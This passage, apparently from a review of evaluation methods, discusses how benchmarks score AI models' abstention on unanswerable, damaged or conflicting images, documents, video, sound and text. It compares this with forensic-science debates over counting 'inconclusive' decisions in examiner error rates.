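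A method that took less compute was to have Claude first list what evidence was present and what was missing. On the exam questions, Claude then got 64.3% of the answerable items right and abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable ones, a better balance than it achieved with any checking agent. On the documents, the same prompt made it abstain too much, and its accuracy on answerable items dropped to 46.4%.

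Claude's abstention rate also depended on how an item had been made unanswerable. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 78.5% of exam items whose question no longer made sense, but on only 43.3% of those with a blurred, darkened or blocked picture and 26.2% of those with parts of the picture masked or cropped away. On documents, it abstained on 86.4% of items with hidden or erased evidence and 37.6% of those with a contradictory caption. Some of these groups are small (60 blurred or darkened pictures, for example), but the differences are large. A model that abstains when a page is missing may still answer when only a few pixels of the relevant object remain.

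The marking may be unfair on two kinds of item. One darkening method divided every brightness value by 15, which leaves up to 18 of the usual 256 levels. Brightening the picture might recover coarse shapes, so a system with image tools could have good grounds for an answer that is marked wrong. Another method changed figures in a document and erased some of the text. A model that correctly reads an altered figure gets no credit, although it may have had little sign of the change. It would be fairer to ask separately what the page shows and what the original said.

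Madhusudhan and colleagues also compare the models with human experts, but they estimated the experts' performance from earlier results instead of testing people on these items. So the comparison can't show which damaged pictures a person could still read.

### Conflicting sight, sound and text

The 2026 *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, or OMD-Bench, tests what models do when a video, a sound recording and a written description disagree. Each item starts with all three about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and a question that depends on recognising it. The testers then replace none, one, two or all three with material about something else. With 255 questions, eight combinations of original and replaced material, and two collections of media, the benchmark has 4,080 items. Before the test, people could recognise the subject from any one of the three at least 93% of the time, so none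 was much harder to recognise than the others.

Every question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. Based on the evidence, human annotators judged abstention correct for 1% to 2% of the items with two of the three channels replaced and about 98% of those with all three replaced. Without step-by-step reasoning, the ten models, all now fairly old, abstained too often on the first group (5% to 44% of items) and too rarely on the second (14% to 81%).

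The models also relied most on the text. Replacing the text alone lowered accuracy by 22% on average, compared with 7% for the video and at most 1% for the sound. Accuracy averaged 79.6% when only the text was still about the original subject, and 36.4% when only the sound was. In the shop case, a mistaken written description could therefore outweigh a clear recording.

Step-by-step reasoning brought eight of the ten models closer to the human abstention rates overall. But Gemini 2.0 got worse at recognising complete conflict, and its abstention rate in those cases fell from about 81% to 51% on the synthetic collection.

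The excessive caution may be partly an effect of the multiple-choice format. If a video shows a dog, the sound is a bell and the text describes a guitar, a model can tell which one is original only from the answer options, which often don't fit the replaced channels. When the testers removed the options, two Qwen models' accuracy with two channels replaced fell by more than 60 points. A user with three conflicting records and no list of options has good reason to want the model to abstain.

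OMD-Bench replaces channels rather than removing them, so it can't show how models handle a silent video or a missing description. A test for shop recordings should include both missing and conflicting channels. If the soundtrack is missing, the system should rely on what remains, but if it conflicts with the other channels, that is a reason to doubt that the files belong together.

### How forensic scientists count "inconclusive"

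Forensic scientists have the same scoring problem when they measure examiners' error rates. Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive decision can be correct or incorrect. An examiner makes a mistake by declining to give a conclusion when the marks on a cartridge case are clear enough to support one, or by identifying a gun when the marks aren't clear enough, even if it was the right gun. Dror and Scurich suggest using a panel of experts or the majority view of the examiners in a study to decide which comparisons can support a conclusion.

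*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* sets out the replies. Arkes and Koehler objected that an inconclusive decision is not a claim about where a mark came from, so the true source can't make it right or wrong. Biedermann and Kotsoglou objected to scoring examiners against a "forensically correct" answer that has no independent ground truth. A panel can agree on such an answer and still be mistaken about what the marks would support. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues had already used decision theory to defend inconclusive decisions in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said* (2019), much as Chow's rule justifies abstention.

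The choice can change an error rate considerably. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* describes how researchers recalculated the results of earlier firearms studies, once with every inconclusive decision counted as correct and once with every one counted as an error. A study of handwriting examiners provides the figures for a worked case. The examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly attributed 114 pairs to the same person. According to Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, leaving out the inconclusive decisions reduces the total to 3,166, so 547 decisions were inconclusive:

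| Treatment of the 547 inconclusive decisions | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the total, not counted as errors | 114 ÷ 3,713 | 3.1% |
| Left out | 114 ÷ 3,166 | 3.6% |
| Counted as errors | 661 ÷ 3,713 | 17.8% |

Kukucka considers the first rate misleading because it treats inconclusive decisions as correct. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) respond that they count these decisions as neither errors nor correct answers, and that their study also reports the rate he prefers. The two sides also disagree about hedged conclusions. The 114 errors include only definite statements, and Kukucka would add cases in which an examiner wrongly judged that the same person had "probably" written both samples.

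An error rate that leaves out inconclusive decisions is the error rate among the answers, so it has that measure's weakness. Albright points out that the inconclusive option removes the comparisons in which noise makes mistakes likely. The remaining comparisons are mostly easy, so the results are little evidence of how well an examiner would judge a hard one. This is another reason to collect a best guess for every item in a test.

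Error rates alone can also make a useless method look perfect. An examiner who always says "inconclusive" never makes a false identification or a false exclusion. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* therefore recommends publishing the full table of identifications, inconclusive decisions and exclusions, separately for same-source and different-source pairs. It compares two hypothetical methods, each with 1% false identifications and 1% false exclusions. The first is inconclusive on 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, and the second has those figures reversed. An inconclusive result is evidence against a common source if it comes from the first method (a likelihood ratio of 1 to 4) and evidence for one if it comes from the second (4 to 1).

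The paper also offers a way to keep part of Dror and Scurich's idea. A laboratory can write down in advance how much detail a conclusion requires. A reviewer can then judge an inconclusive decision appropriate or inappropriate by whether the examiner followed that rule, without calling it true or false. For an AI system, a reviewer can similarly check whether it abstained when its confidence was below its stated threshold or the picture failed its quality check.

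Benchmark designers have an advantage over forensic scientists because they can remove the answer from an input. If the question is the colour of a jacket in an image, and a grey block covers the whole jacket and nothing else reveals its colour, abstention is right and any answer is unjustified. On a sharp original, abstaining withholds an available answer, and how much this matters depends on the user. On a badly damaged copy that some people can read and others can't, the designer has no sound basis for marking abstention right or wrong. The designer should instead publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each level of damage, alongside the results for skilled people.

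A leaderboard with a single score has to state both the penalty for errors and the share of unanswerable items, because either can change the ranking. With a one-point penalty, Claude's standard set-up scores about 303 on the answerable document questions in Madhusudhan and colleagues' test, slightly ahead of the checking agent's 292. When the unanswerable questions are included, the scores fall to about −269 and 190.
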